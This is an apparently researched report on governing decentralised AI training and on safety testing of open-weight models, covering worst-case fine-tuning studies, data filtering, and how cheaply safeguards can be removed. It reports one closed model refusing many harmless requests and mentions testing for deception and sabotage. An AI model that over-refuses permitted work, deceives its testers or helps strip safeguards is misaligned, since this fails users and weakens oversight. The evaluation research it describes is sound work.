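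A power to halt is useful in an emergency because a few people can use it quickly without asking everyone else, but this also means that developers who build on the network have to trust those people. Without the power, another theft on Bittensor could continue until the wallets were empty. Keeping it makes Bittensor's promise that nobody is in charge untrue and gives any developer in a dispute with the keyholders reason to worry.

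The planned system doesn't resolve this. It sends every privileged operation through the same two stages, so an urgent change would need approval from two keyholders and then 24 of 32 reviewers, or else a wait of at least a day. In 2024 the foundation stopped the chain in 15 minutes by cutting off its validators, which relied on control of the machines. As long as the foundation runs key nodes, it may keep that ability under any voting rules, in which case the new system would limit its formal powers more than its practical ones.

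A narrower emergency power would be easier to defend. A network could let a few people pause transactions for a day but not rewrite the software. They would have to publish their reasons and get a larger group's consent to extend the pause. Users would still have to trust these people, but with less power.

Halting the chain can delay a training run and make it more expensive, but it may not end the run. If the keyholders had stopped Bittensor while Covenant-72B was training, they would have interrupted the payments and the scoring. Every peer would still have had a recent copy of the model, and a group of them could have carried on elsewhere under a new validator. Dare said his team would continue its work outside Bittensor.

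### Who admits participants to other networks

On Bittensor, the people who run the chain are separate from those who run a training project. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, another startup that trains models over the internet, have each done more of both jobs themselves.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* says that a coordinator is the authority on the state of each training run on the company's network, Psyche. The coordinator is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, so no server at Nous Research has to keep the official record. The company's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* calls the network "censorship-resistant", but also says the company would screen computing providers centrally during the test phase and open the network to everyone later. A run can be open to anyone or limited to a trusted group. OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized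 AI revolution* therefore calls the early network "semi-permissioned".

| Run or network | Who admitted participants | Who controlled the updates |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect approved them | Participants, under Prime Intellect's rules |
| INTELLECT-2 | Anyone could produce attempts at problems | Prime Intellect's trusted cluster |
| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect trained it centrally | Prime Intellect |
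| Psyche's test network | Nous Research screened them | Participants, with the contract tracking the run |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the hardware could join | Participants, with a validator choosing whose work counted |

A smart contract applies the same rules to everyone, but somebody still has to write those rules and decide when to change them. Some operators also still control who can join, even after the early experiments. To join a 2026 training run by Pluralis Research, a new machine downloads the model's weights and then waits for authorisation, according to the instructions in *Running Agora*. Regulators can approach these companies, at least for now. Permissionless entry, which Nous Research presents as a goal, removes one of the companies' controls.

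Neither Prime Intellect nor Nous Research is committed to using decentralised training for every model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, but Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally. Nous Research used Psyche to train Consilience 40B and announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the network would train several new models in parallel, with more emphasis on their quality than on proving that the method works. A company's reputation for decentralised training therefore does not reliably indicate how it trained a particular model.

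### How large the runs have become

Regulators often use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models deserve attention. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For Covenant-72B:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

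This is about 1/21 of the 10²⁵ level used in EU law and 1/210 of the 10²⁶ level used in Californian law. Fine-tuning the chat version afterwards added only about 1 per cent.

Covenant AI called this the largest decentralised pre-training run in history. It had the most weights, but may not have used the most computation. Epoch AI had estimated that the largest earlier runs, including INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B, used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations.

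Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in decentralised runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, from a tiny base. That is about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for the largest centralised runs. At those rates, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years and reach the legal thresholds much sooner. The table starts from Covenant-72B in March 2026 and includes a slower growth rate for comparison.

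| Growth per year | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 5-fold | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |

The slower rate may fit recent training runs better. Covenant-72B used only about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did in 2024, and no more than the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025.

These projects probably have more trouble gathering enough chips and keeping them working together for long enough than with the connections between computers. Epoch AI calculated that better compression would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, and 64 times the computation if the training text grew in proportion. Covenant-72B came close to that size, but its developers used only a tenth more text than was used for INTELLECT-1.

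Epoch AI used two precedents to estimate how many chips a network might gather. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the EU level. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The Folding@home comparison overstates what decentralised training could do, because protein simulation and AI training are very different workloads, as Kryś and colleagues caution. The Bitcoin comparison is only about money, since Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train AI models.

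From these precedents, Epoch AI concluded that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough for another three to six years of growth at the current pace, but probably would not catch up with the largest centralised runs this decade. Extrapolating from small experiments, Epoch AI also estimates that a decentralised run with 10,000 participants might need six times as much computation as a centralised one to produce an equally good model.

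The main newer sign of ambition is a plan, described by BlockEden.xyz in April 2026, to train a trillion-weight model on the subnet that Covenant AI had left. Its size alone would not put it over the thresholds. If the model used all its weights for every token and trained on as much text as Covenant-72B, it would need about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold.

### Which levers remain

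Training spread over many sites weakens monitoring that depends on finding large data centres, but governments have other ways to intervene. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 of them. Several are available now. Cloud companies can suspend customers and already keep records of the computing they sell, governments can restrict exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and inspectors can visit sites. Ansari considers identity checks on cloud customers feasible in the near term and sees coordination between providers as the main difficulty.

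Identity checks and export controls suit some training runs better than others. Each peer in the Covenant-72B run needed eight B200 chips, so about 20 peers used some 160 at a time. Such servers are expensive and come from few suppliers, so identity checks are practical when participants rent them but not when they own them. Export controls would do little to limit a run this small. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing is equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, and no plausible restriction would leave a country without a few hundred. The controls matter more for a network meant to compete with the largest companies, which is why Kryś and colleagues expect them to remain relevant.

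A government can also approach the people and companies a network depends on. Covenant-72B needed a team to choose the data, a validator to score the work and Cloudflare to store the updates, while the underlying blockchain needed the foundation's keyholders. Each of them could have slowed or stopped the run, or answered questions about it. This approach will work less well if the networks become as decentralised as their founders intend.

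Oversight of a finished model depends partly on where people run it. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 study of how governments might oversee models in use, points out that a decentralised network for running models at least has an identity that somebody can monitor. For a model on a private computer, which has no such identity, the study leaves control of the chips as the fallback.

Engineers have proposed chips that count their own operations, or that stop working unless an authority renews their licence. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to matter. Even on the faster schedule, that would be in the early 2030s. By then, decentralised runs could have passed both thresholds at either growth rate in the table. These controls would also work only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips.

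The political objections may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Close monitoring of computing threatens privacy, and a corrupt government could use it against researchers or competitors. Remote shutdown would give the few countries that dominate chip production power over everyone who buys from them. Some researchers suggest that disabling a chip should require the consent of several governments, but Ansari found no detailed design for this. Such a system would need rules for who holds the keys, how many must agree and what happens when one of them does not reply. Bittensor, a network of 128 subnets, has yet to settle these questions for itself.

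## Whether open models are tested before release

Deciding how tightly to control a model requires knowing what it can do, and for an open-weight model, somebody has to find that out before publication. Since 2025, several developers have run such tests and published some account of them. Each developer decided for itself what to test, what counted as a pass and how much to tell the public.

### Testing what a model could become

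A company that hosts a model can test the whole product, including its filters and misuse detection, and count whatever they block as protection. Users of an open-weight model can remove those layers and retrain the model, so Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider the range of modified versions others might make.

A worst-case evaluation estimates the most harmful performance that an attacker could get from a model by modifying it. The answer depends on the attacker's resources, so the quantity to estimate is

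W(B) = the highest S(θ′) among all versions θ′ that an attacker with resources B could make from the weights θ

Here S is the score on a test of some dangerous ability, and B is the money, skill and data available to an attacker. An ordinary test measures S(θ), the score of the model as released. W(B), the highest score the attacker can reach with those resources, is never lower than S(θ), because the attacker can leave the model unchanged.

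Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary people who rely on tools that others have made, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. Ordinary users can run a model that a professional team has altered, so an evaluator who sets B at the level of ordinary users will underestimate the danger.

Testers cannot try every possible version of a model, so they make a few altered versions and report the highest score, which may still be well below W(B). A high score proves that the model can be dangerous, but a low one may mean only that the testers ran out of time, data or ideas. Tse and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe such tests as providing "tighter upper bounds" on a model's worst behaviour.

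### gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out a detailed early study of the harm that altered versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise developers of other recent open models for estimating harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. They altered the larger gpt-oss model to produce one version that no longer refused and two with extra training to make them as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

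The first version refused almost no requests and kept its general abilities. One of the biology tests asks written questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20 per cent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology scored higher than the experts.

Wallace and colleagues compared this version with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In OpenAI's own tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the altered model scored 3 to 5 points higher on these than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing and about the same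 as o3, which left a smaller safety margin than OpenAI's own tests did.

Extra training in hacking made little difference. The altered model never beat o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, so those unaided scores cannot show which model is the most dangerous. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on hacking puzzles of professional difficulty. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts would probably deter someone who wanted to go unnoticed on a live system.

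A better attacker might have got further than the researchers did. They trained the model on hacking exercises that included no real, previously unknown flaws, and the software around the model was simple. They also did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. However, they did not alter the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. SecureBio's comparison left out two of those rivals, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because they came out after it had finished.

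The study concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing them, and reported that this finding contributed to the decision to release it. OpenAI published the scores and an outline of the method, but kept the altered weights private.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a post that followed 16 days later, describes three kinds of test. The company's own staff looked at dangerous subjects such as biological weapons and hacking, at general misuse, and at harmful requests in 17 languages, including requests made through images and sound. A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. Four outside organisations also had early access, each with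 its own area:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break the company's rules on acceptable behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for deception, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was under test.

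This covers more kinds of harm than the gpt-oss study, and outsiders did more of the work, but the published numbers are less informative. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for two safety tests. On one, StrongREJECT, all nine models in the comparison scored between 98 and 99.8 per cent, so the test barely distinguishes them. The other, FORTRESS, contains adversarial requests, which a model should handle safely, and harmless ones, which it should answer.

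| Model | Weights | Adversarial requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Inkling did well for an open model. Claude Fable 5 was much harder to misuse, but it also did badly on the harmless requests, a problem Hugging Face's staff had with American models when they needed help during the July break-in. However, Inkling's scores describe the model as released, and an attacker would first remove its refusals, the behaviour that users can most easily change. Its abilities would remain, but for weapons, hacking and loss of control the card gives only the company's conclusions, without scores, although the testing included versions with their refusals suppressed.

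Inkling was judged unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. This is a test of marginal risk, and GLM-5.2 had become part of the baseline a month earlier. If a careless competitor releases a dangerous model, a careful company that uses this standard may then release an equally dangerous one. Thinking Machines Lab recognises part of this problem, calling such a finding "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

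### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, quote a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, since it wrote its risk framework with Z.AI.

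By then the model had been tested extensively. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities and six security companies or laboratories that took part. They found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 major software projects, and classed more than 1,000 of them as medium to high risk. On CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, compared with 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. These results are good evidence of what the model can do, but much weaker evidence of how well its safeguards work, because a tester who uses a model to search for flaws in Android doesn't need to bypass them.

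The additional two weeks were meant for safety work. Vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, as scheduled. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, repeats the company's statement that it had carried out a comprehensive evaluation, but gives no findings. Anthropic later found that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards, so either the evaluation missed this weakness or Z.AI did not consider it a reason to stop the release.

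Z.AI also promised to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. It can enforce this on its own service but not on downloaded copies, so *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the company's guardrails as temporary, unlike the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to IT之家, the licence also requires an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to others as a service, but smaller hosts need no review.

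Moonshot went further and changed the model itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the gain, and the new model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor. The 81 per cent score is also for the model as released. A worst-case evaluation would have to measure how many of the 9.5 lost points someone could restore with further training.

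Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, though he considers its account of the reduction unusually frank. Outsiders could use the model through Moonshot's service from late October but could not examine the weights until 4 November. Moonshot's reduction was real, but AISI still found the resulting model about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Mythos 5.

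### Whether a bad result could have stopped a release

| Release | Who tested | How the tests could affect the release | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, with SecureBio | OpenAI considered the results before deciding | Scores for the original and altered versions, and an outline of the method |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab and four outside organisations | The company considered the results before deciding | Refusal scores, conclusions about dangerous abilities, and a later post about the testing |
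| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI and vetted security partners | Z.AI could have extended a two-week delay | Hacking scores |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Moonshot altered the model before publishing the weights | Hacking scores before and after the change |

Each of the four developers could have held its model back, and only the developer could make that decision. SecureBio and Apollo Research could report a danger but could not prevent a release. Z.AI and Moonshot also announced release dates for their weights in advance. A company that misses such a date has to explain the delay to customers and investors, which puts pressure on the people who run the tests. These developers both measured the risk and decided which of the zones proposed by Tse and colleagues it fell into.

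The table cannot show how often testing works, because it contains only models that developers released. If a company quietly abandoned a model because of its test results, outsiders would probably never know. The four cases do show that a developer can do worst-case testing before release, and that outsiders can take part without the weights becoming public.

Closed labs have a similar gap in testing. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that AI companies generally do not test versions trained for a dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and the author found limited evidence that it had followed through. Skipping these tests is less serious for a closed model because outsiders cannot retrain it freely, but it would matter a great deal if someone stole the weights.

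The method is also immature. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites proposals on how to estimate how the loss of safeguards depends on an attacker's time, data and effort. In the notation used above, this is how W(B) rises with B. A developer that knew this curve could say how much money or skill would make its model dangerous. Existing studies usually measure one point on the curve at best.

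### What decentralised projects publish

The technical report on *Covenant-72B* contains no safety evaluation. Its developers tested the base model and the chat version on 13 different benchmarks, covering subjects such as school science, mathematics, common sense and following instructions. None of them tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, or how much it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. The chat version was fine-tuned on conversation, code, mathematics, science and agentic tasks, and the report mentions no refusal training. The closest the report comes to discussing safety is a sample prompt that asks the chat model for four bullet points on the benefits and risks of open-source AI.

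This is one project's record, and other decentralised projects may do more. The omission is also defensible. Covenant-72B performs at about the level of models from 2023, so its marginal risk is probably very small, and Tse and colleagues would ask only for simplified checks on a model so far behind the best. The developers also published the final weights and intermediate versions under a permissive licence, so anyone who doubts that the model is harmless can test it and find out at what stage of training an ability appeared.

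The defence will weaken if decentralised projects catch up. A company such as Z.AI or Moonshot can also finish training, test the model and then decide whether to publish it, but in an open run like Covenant-72B, training and release happen together. Every peer in that run held a complete copy of the model, so by the time there was a final model to test, dozens of strangers already had the weights or something very close to them.

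A project could respond by testing the model at regular intervals and agreeing in advance on a score that would stop training. The validator already measures the model in every round, which would limit the added expense. But worst-case tests require extra training of the altered versions, and somebody would have to pay for that and have the authority to halt the run. Even if the run were halted, peers could continue training their own copies. Designs that split the weights among participants, such as the one Pluralis Research is developing, could restore the interval between training and release, provided that no group of participants can reassemble them.

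### Who tests the derivatives

People other than the developer make most versions of an open model. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* counts 7,000 open models that have had their safeguards deliberately removed, and warns that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so protective training can only make removing them expensive.

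Testing each of these models thoroughly would be too expensive. If a worst-case study cost $1 million, the bottom of the range that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker's computing, 7,000 of them would cost $7 billion. Most of that work would be unnecessary, because a worst-case evaluation of the original model is meant to imitate a derivative without safeguards. One good study before release can therefore cover thousands of later derivatives. It will miss those whose makers had better data or methods than the evaluators, which is a reason to repeat the study when techniques improve.

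Derivatives that look harmless need a different kind of test, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. The original developer's study is little help, since it doesn't show whether the modified version still behaves as its users expect. Testing that version on a set of harmful and harmless requests would often reveal the damage, and would take far fewer resources than a worst-case study. The *Inkling Model Card* advises businesses to evaluate safety and fairness for their own purpose and users before they deploy the model, but this advice is not binding.

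Hardware is a further expense. Inkling at full precision needs at least two terabytes of graphics memory, or eight Nvidia B300 chips or sixteen H200s. A compressed version runs on four B300s, so many people will use compressed copies. Tse and colleagues list compression among the changes that a model's safeguards must withstand.

Readers of a modified model's page can easily get the impression that somebody has tested that version. Hugging Face's *Inkling Small MXFP4* describes a copy of the smaller Inkling model that a user compressed from 532 to 163 gigabytes. It explains which parts the user compressed, then reproduces the original model card in full. Thinking Machines Lab's *inkling NVFP4*, the page for another compressed version, repeats the statement that "we conducted safety evaluations ahead of release". Compression may well have done no harm in either case, but a statement about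 testing stays attached to a model as people copy it, whether or not anyone has tested the copy.

A hosting platform could address part of this problem with little effort by labelling safety results with the exact version tested and running a short automatic test on the most downloaded derivatives. This would give some scrutiny to the few models that account for most downloads, but a malicious user could still choose one of the thousands of rarely used models that the platform hadn't tested.

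### Whether later testing makes up for weak testing before release

Supporters of open models can reply that a company's own tests matter less when anybody can check its work. Government institutes have done some of the best checking. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed and allowed help with developing cyberattacks. Such an institute can test models from many developers in the same way, and does not profit if one of them does well. Because the weights were open, CAISI also needed no permission to test the model. An American agency might otherwise have waited a long time for a Chinese company to offer it early access.

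Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. Anyone who wanted to use the model in an attack could have downloaded it in the meantime. The British institute's findings on Kimi K3.1 Pro and the discovery that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox also came weeks after the developers released the weights.

A simple calculation shows what the delay costs. Suppose that a developer's own tests have a 60 per cent chance of finding a given dangerous flaw, and that each of 20 outside groups has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, independently of the others. Between them, the outsiders will find it with a probability of

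1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

This is better than the developer can do alone. If the model is closed, the developer can then repair it for everyone, and the delay may do little damage. If the weights are public, the 40 per cent of flaws that the developer missed are already in the hands of attackers, and the outsiders' success comes too late to keep them there. Now suppose that the developer invites ten of those groups to test the model before release. The chance of finding the flaw in time becomes

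1 − 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

Different groups often use similar tests and miss the same things, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. The example still suggests that any developer could get most of the benefit of many evaluators before release by giving them access to the model.

Businesses can also use late findings to decide which models to avoid, and defenders can use them to anticipate attacks. The findings put pressure on the developer to do better next time. Thinking Machines Lab's policy is that each release should inform the next. GLM's history gives limited support to the hope that developers will improve. CAISI reported its concerns about GLM-5.2's safeguards five weeks before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Z.AI delayed releasing the new model's weights for safety testing, which may or may not have been a response to CAISI's report. The model it then published had safeguards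 that outsiders again found easy to get past.

Developers could give outside evaluators the weights in confidence when they announce a model. Z.AI could have done this 14 days before it released GLM-5.3's weights to the public, and Moonshot about 11 days before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's. CAISI needed 22 days to test GLM-5.2, so at that pace it would still have been testing either model when the weights became public.

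## What community-run projects have done about safety

The companies behind gpt-oss, Inkling, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro employed staff to test their models before release. Volunteer and public projects often have no safety team or steady income, yet some have done careful safety work. Their research on training data compares well with what companies have published. They have had more trouble with work that continues after a release, such as correcting documentation and answering complaints.

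### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience began in January 2021 with a request for time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Its founders objected that companies were training most large language models in private, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), written by members of the project, reports that more than 1,200 people registered and that contributions to the released work could be traced to 365 of them. Most participants were not paid for taking part.

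The project produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that handles 46 human languages. Training it would have cost an estimated $2 million to $5 million on a commercial cloud.

BigScience took up safety and ethics before training, an approach its members contrasted with a habit of "train first, ask questions later". They wrote an ethical charter that, according to *BLOOM* (2022), emphasised inclusivity and diversity, openness and reproducibility, and responsibility. Thirty legal scholars spent a week studying the laws that might apply in different countries. Other groups chose the languages deliberately, looked for sources of text, and drew up a standard agreement between data providers and hosts.

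Members debated the licence more, and first considered banning commercial use. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) explains that they found "commercial" hard to define and often a poor guide to harm, since a free service can spread disinformation just as a paid one can. They instead let anyone use the model but prohibited particular uses, drawing on the draft EU AI Act and on the misuses listed in BLOOM's documentation, such as impersonating people or monitoring them without consent.

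Much of this depended on a company, Hugging Face. BigScience made decisions by consensus, and when that was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own people to solve the problem. Two of its employees managed the programme, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have succeeded without this help.

The timetable also depended on the supercomputer, because the project had computing time only for a fixed period. Ideally, the members would have agreed on rules for handling data before they looked for sources, and analysed the collected text before they trained on it. Instead, they had to do many of these jobs at once. A project with a fixed allocation may lose its only chance to train if it waits another month for its data team, whereas a company can postpone the run.

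### What happened to BLOOM's safeguards

BigScience's organised work ended with a workshop on 27 May 2022. BLOOM had been training since March and was not released until July, so the volunteers had begun to disperse before there was a finished model to evaluate.

Jernite and colleagues had planned to keep BLOOM's model card, the page that documents the model, as a "living document" and add new test results as they arrived. In September 2025 the card, BigScience's *bloom*, was still dated July 2022. It had a red warning that earlier evaluation results were wrong and had appeared without the evaluation group's approval, and that corrections were under way. Only results from a programming test remained. The card still listed the carbon emissions and a breakdown of the participants as "forthcoming".

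BLOOM's evaluations appeared in research papers but not on its model card, so anyone who relied on the card would have missed them. The practical harm was probably small, since far better models had replaced BLOOM by then. It was still a clear failure of upkeep. Correcting the card might have taken a few days, but nobody was responsible for it after the project ended.

BigScience's charter, licence and data agreement were still available on its Hugging Face page in 2025, with dates from September 2024, so somebody had maintained them. But keeping a licence online takes much less work than looking for people who break it. BigScience never became a legal entity, partly because setting one up would have taken too long, so it could not raise money or hire anyone to look for violations.

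The same gap weakens BigScience's charter. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) compares such charters with a company's code of ethics. An employer can sanction an employee who breaks the code, but in AI development it is often hard even to identify who was morally responsible. A volunteer who ignored the charter risked disapproval and perhaps exclusion, but exclusion meant little once the project had largely ended in May 2022.

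### BigCode and the right to opt out

BigCode, a follow-up project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, built models that write computer code. Public code often contains its authors' names and email addresses, and sometimes passwords. BigCode paid about 1,400 crowd workers to label such details in 12,000 samples, trained a detector on the labels, and used it to mask personal data before training its StarCoder model.

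BigCode also let programmers check whether its dataset included their code and ask to have it removed. Most AI developers at the time did not offer this option, but it relied on programmers hearing about the dataset and making a request. Opting out also affects only later versions of the dataset, not models already trained on the code.

Once BigCode had built its detector, anyone could reuse it, even if the project closed. But the opt-out works only as long as somebody reads the requests, confirms that each one comes from the owner of the code, and publishes a new version of the dataset.

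### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) is the strongest safety research from a community group. The study tested whether removing text about biological threats from a model's training data would produce a model that is hard to make dangerous later. EleutherAI, a non-profit that began as an online community of volunteers, did the work with AISI and the University of Oxford.

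Their filter worked in up to three steps:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biological subjects that could bear on weapons. These terms formed a blocklist.
2. Software searched every training document for the terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92 per cent.
3. A small classifier, a model trained to sort text, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

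The third step keeps harmless text from being removed. A leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs may mention pathogens, but it won't help anyone build a weapon. The researchers skipped this step for some of the data, which made the filter stricter but meant it removed more harmless documents.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Each model saw 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were higher-quality text for a final phase. The main comparison was between three models:

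| Model | Documents removed from the main data | Documents removed from the final-phase data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% |

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge safely by using multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when the prompt left out the answer options. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their performance outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and language.

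#### Resistance to later training

In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps, to see whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models learned some of it but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

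One such safeguard is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up. It worked about as well as filtering until someone modified the model. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no harmful intent, quickly disabled it, while the filtered models still lacked the forbidden knowledge.

Filtering also took little computation. The classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The full experiment took far more, because each version of the data required training a new model. The non-profit needed other organisations' computers to do the research. The cloud company CoreWeave donated chips for developing the filters, and the attacks ran on a British public cluster.

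#### What a filter cannot prevent

A model can use information it hasn't learned if someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did badly from memory but well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupted the model's use of the supplied text, but an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the text got past every defence in the study.

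Filtering also works poorly against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. A model can insult people without training on a particular set of documents, and other researchers have found that removing toxic text sometimes makes a model easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much better for precise technical facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, than for general tendencies. Hacking is a difficult case because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

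### What later studies found

Later experiments confirmed that filtering limits what a model learns, and several improved on the method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the rest of a history book that contained one medical sentence. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though the largest model was tiny by current standards. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite a common worry that they could not.

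Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the removed documents as a second defence. Every 50 training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to bring the model back to the unfiltered model's level on such papers:

| Protection, for a model with about 1 billion weights | Tokens needed to undo it |
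|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The 20-fold improvement over document filtering started from a very low base. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, and even 2.09 million is about 0.01 per cent of the model's training data. These figures are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a larger model and tested its ability to answer questions. Predicting medical text as well as another model does not guarantee equal medical knowledge, and the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one after further fine-tuning. But the experiment suggests that a determined attacker would have the resources to get past either defence.

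*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. It concludes that an attacker could reverse the filtering for less than $100, though the *Deep Ignorance* experiment did not fully restore the missing knowledge, so the true cost may be somewhat higher.

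This estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues argued that collecting this text could be the real obstacle, since the dataset used in their test and similar ones had cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense would stop many people, unless a well-funded group published its dataset or its modified model.

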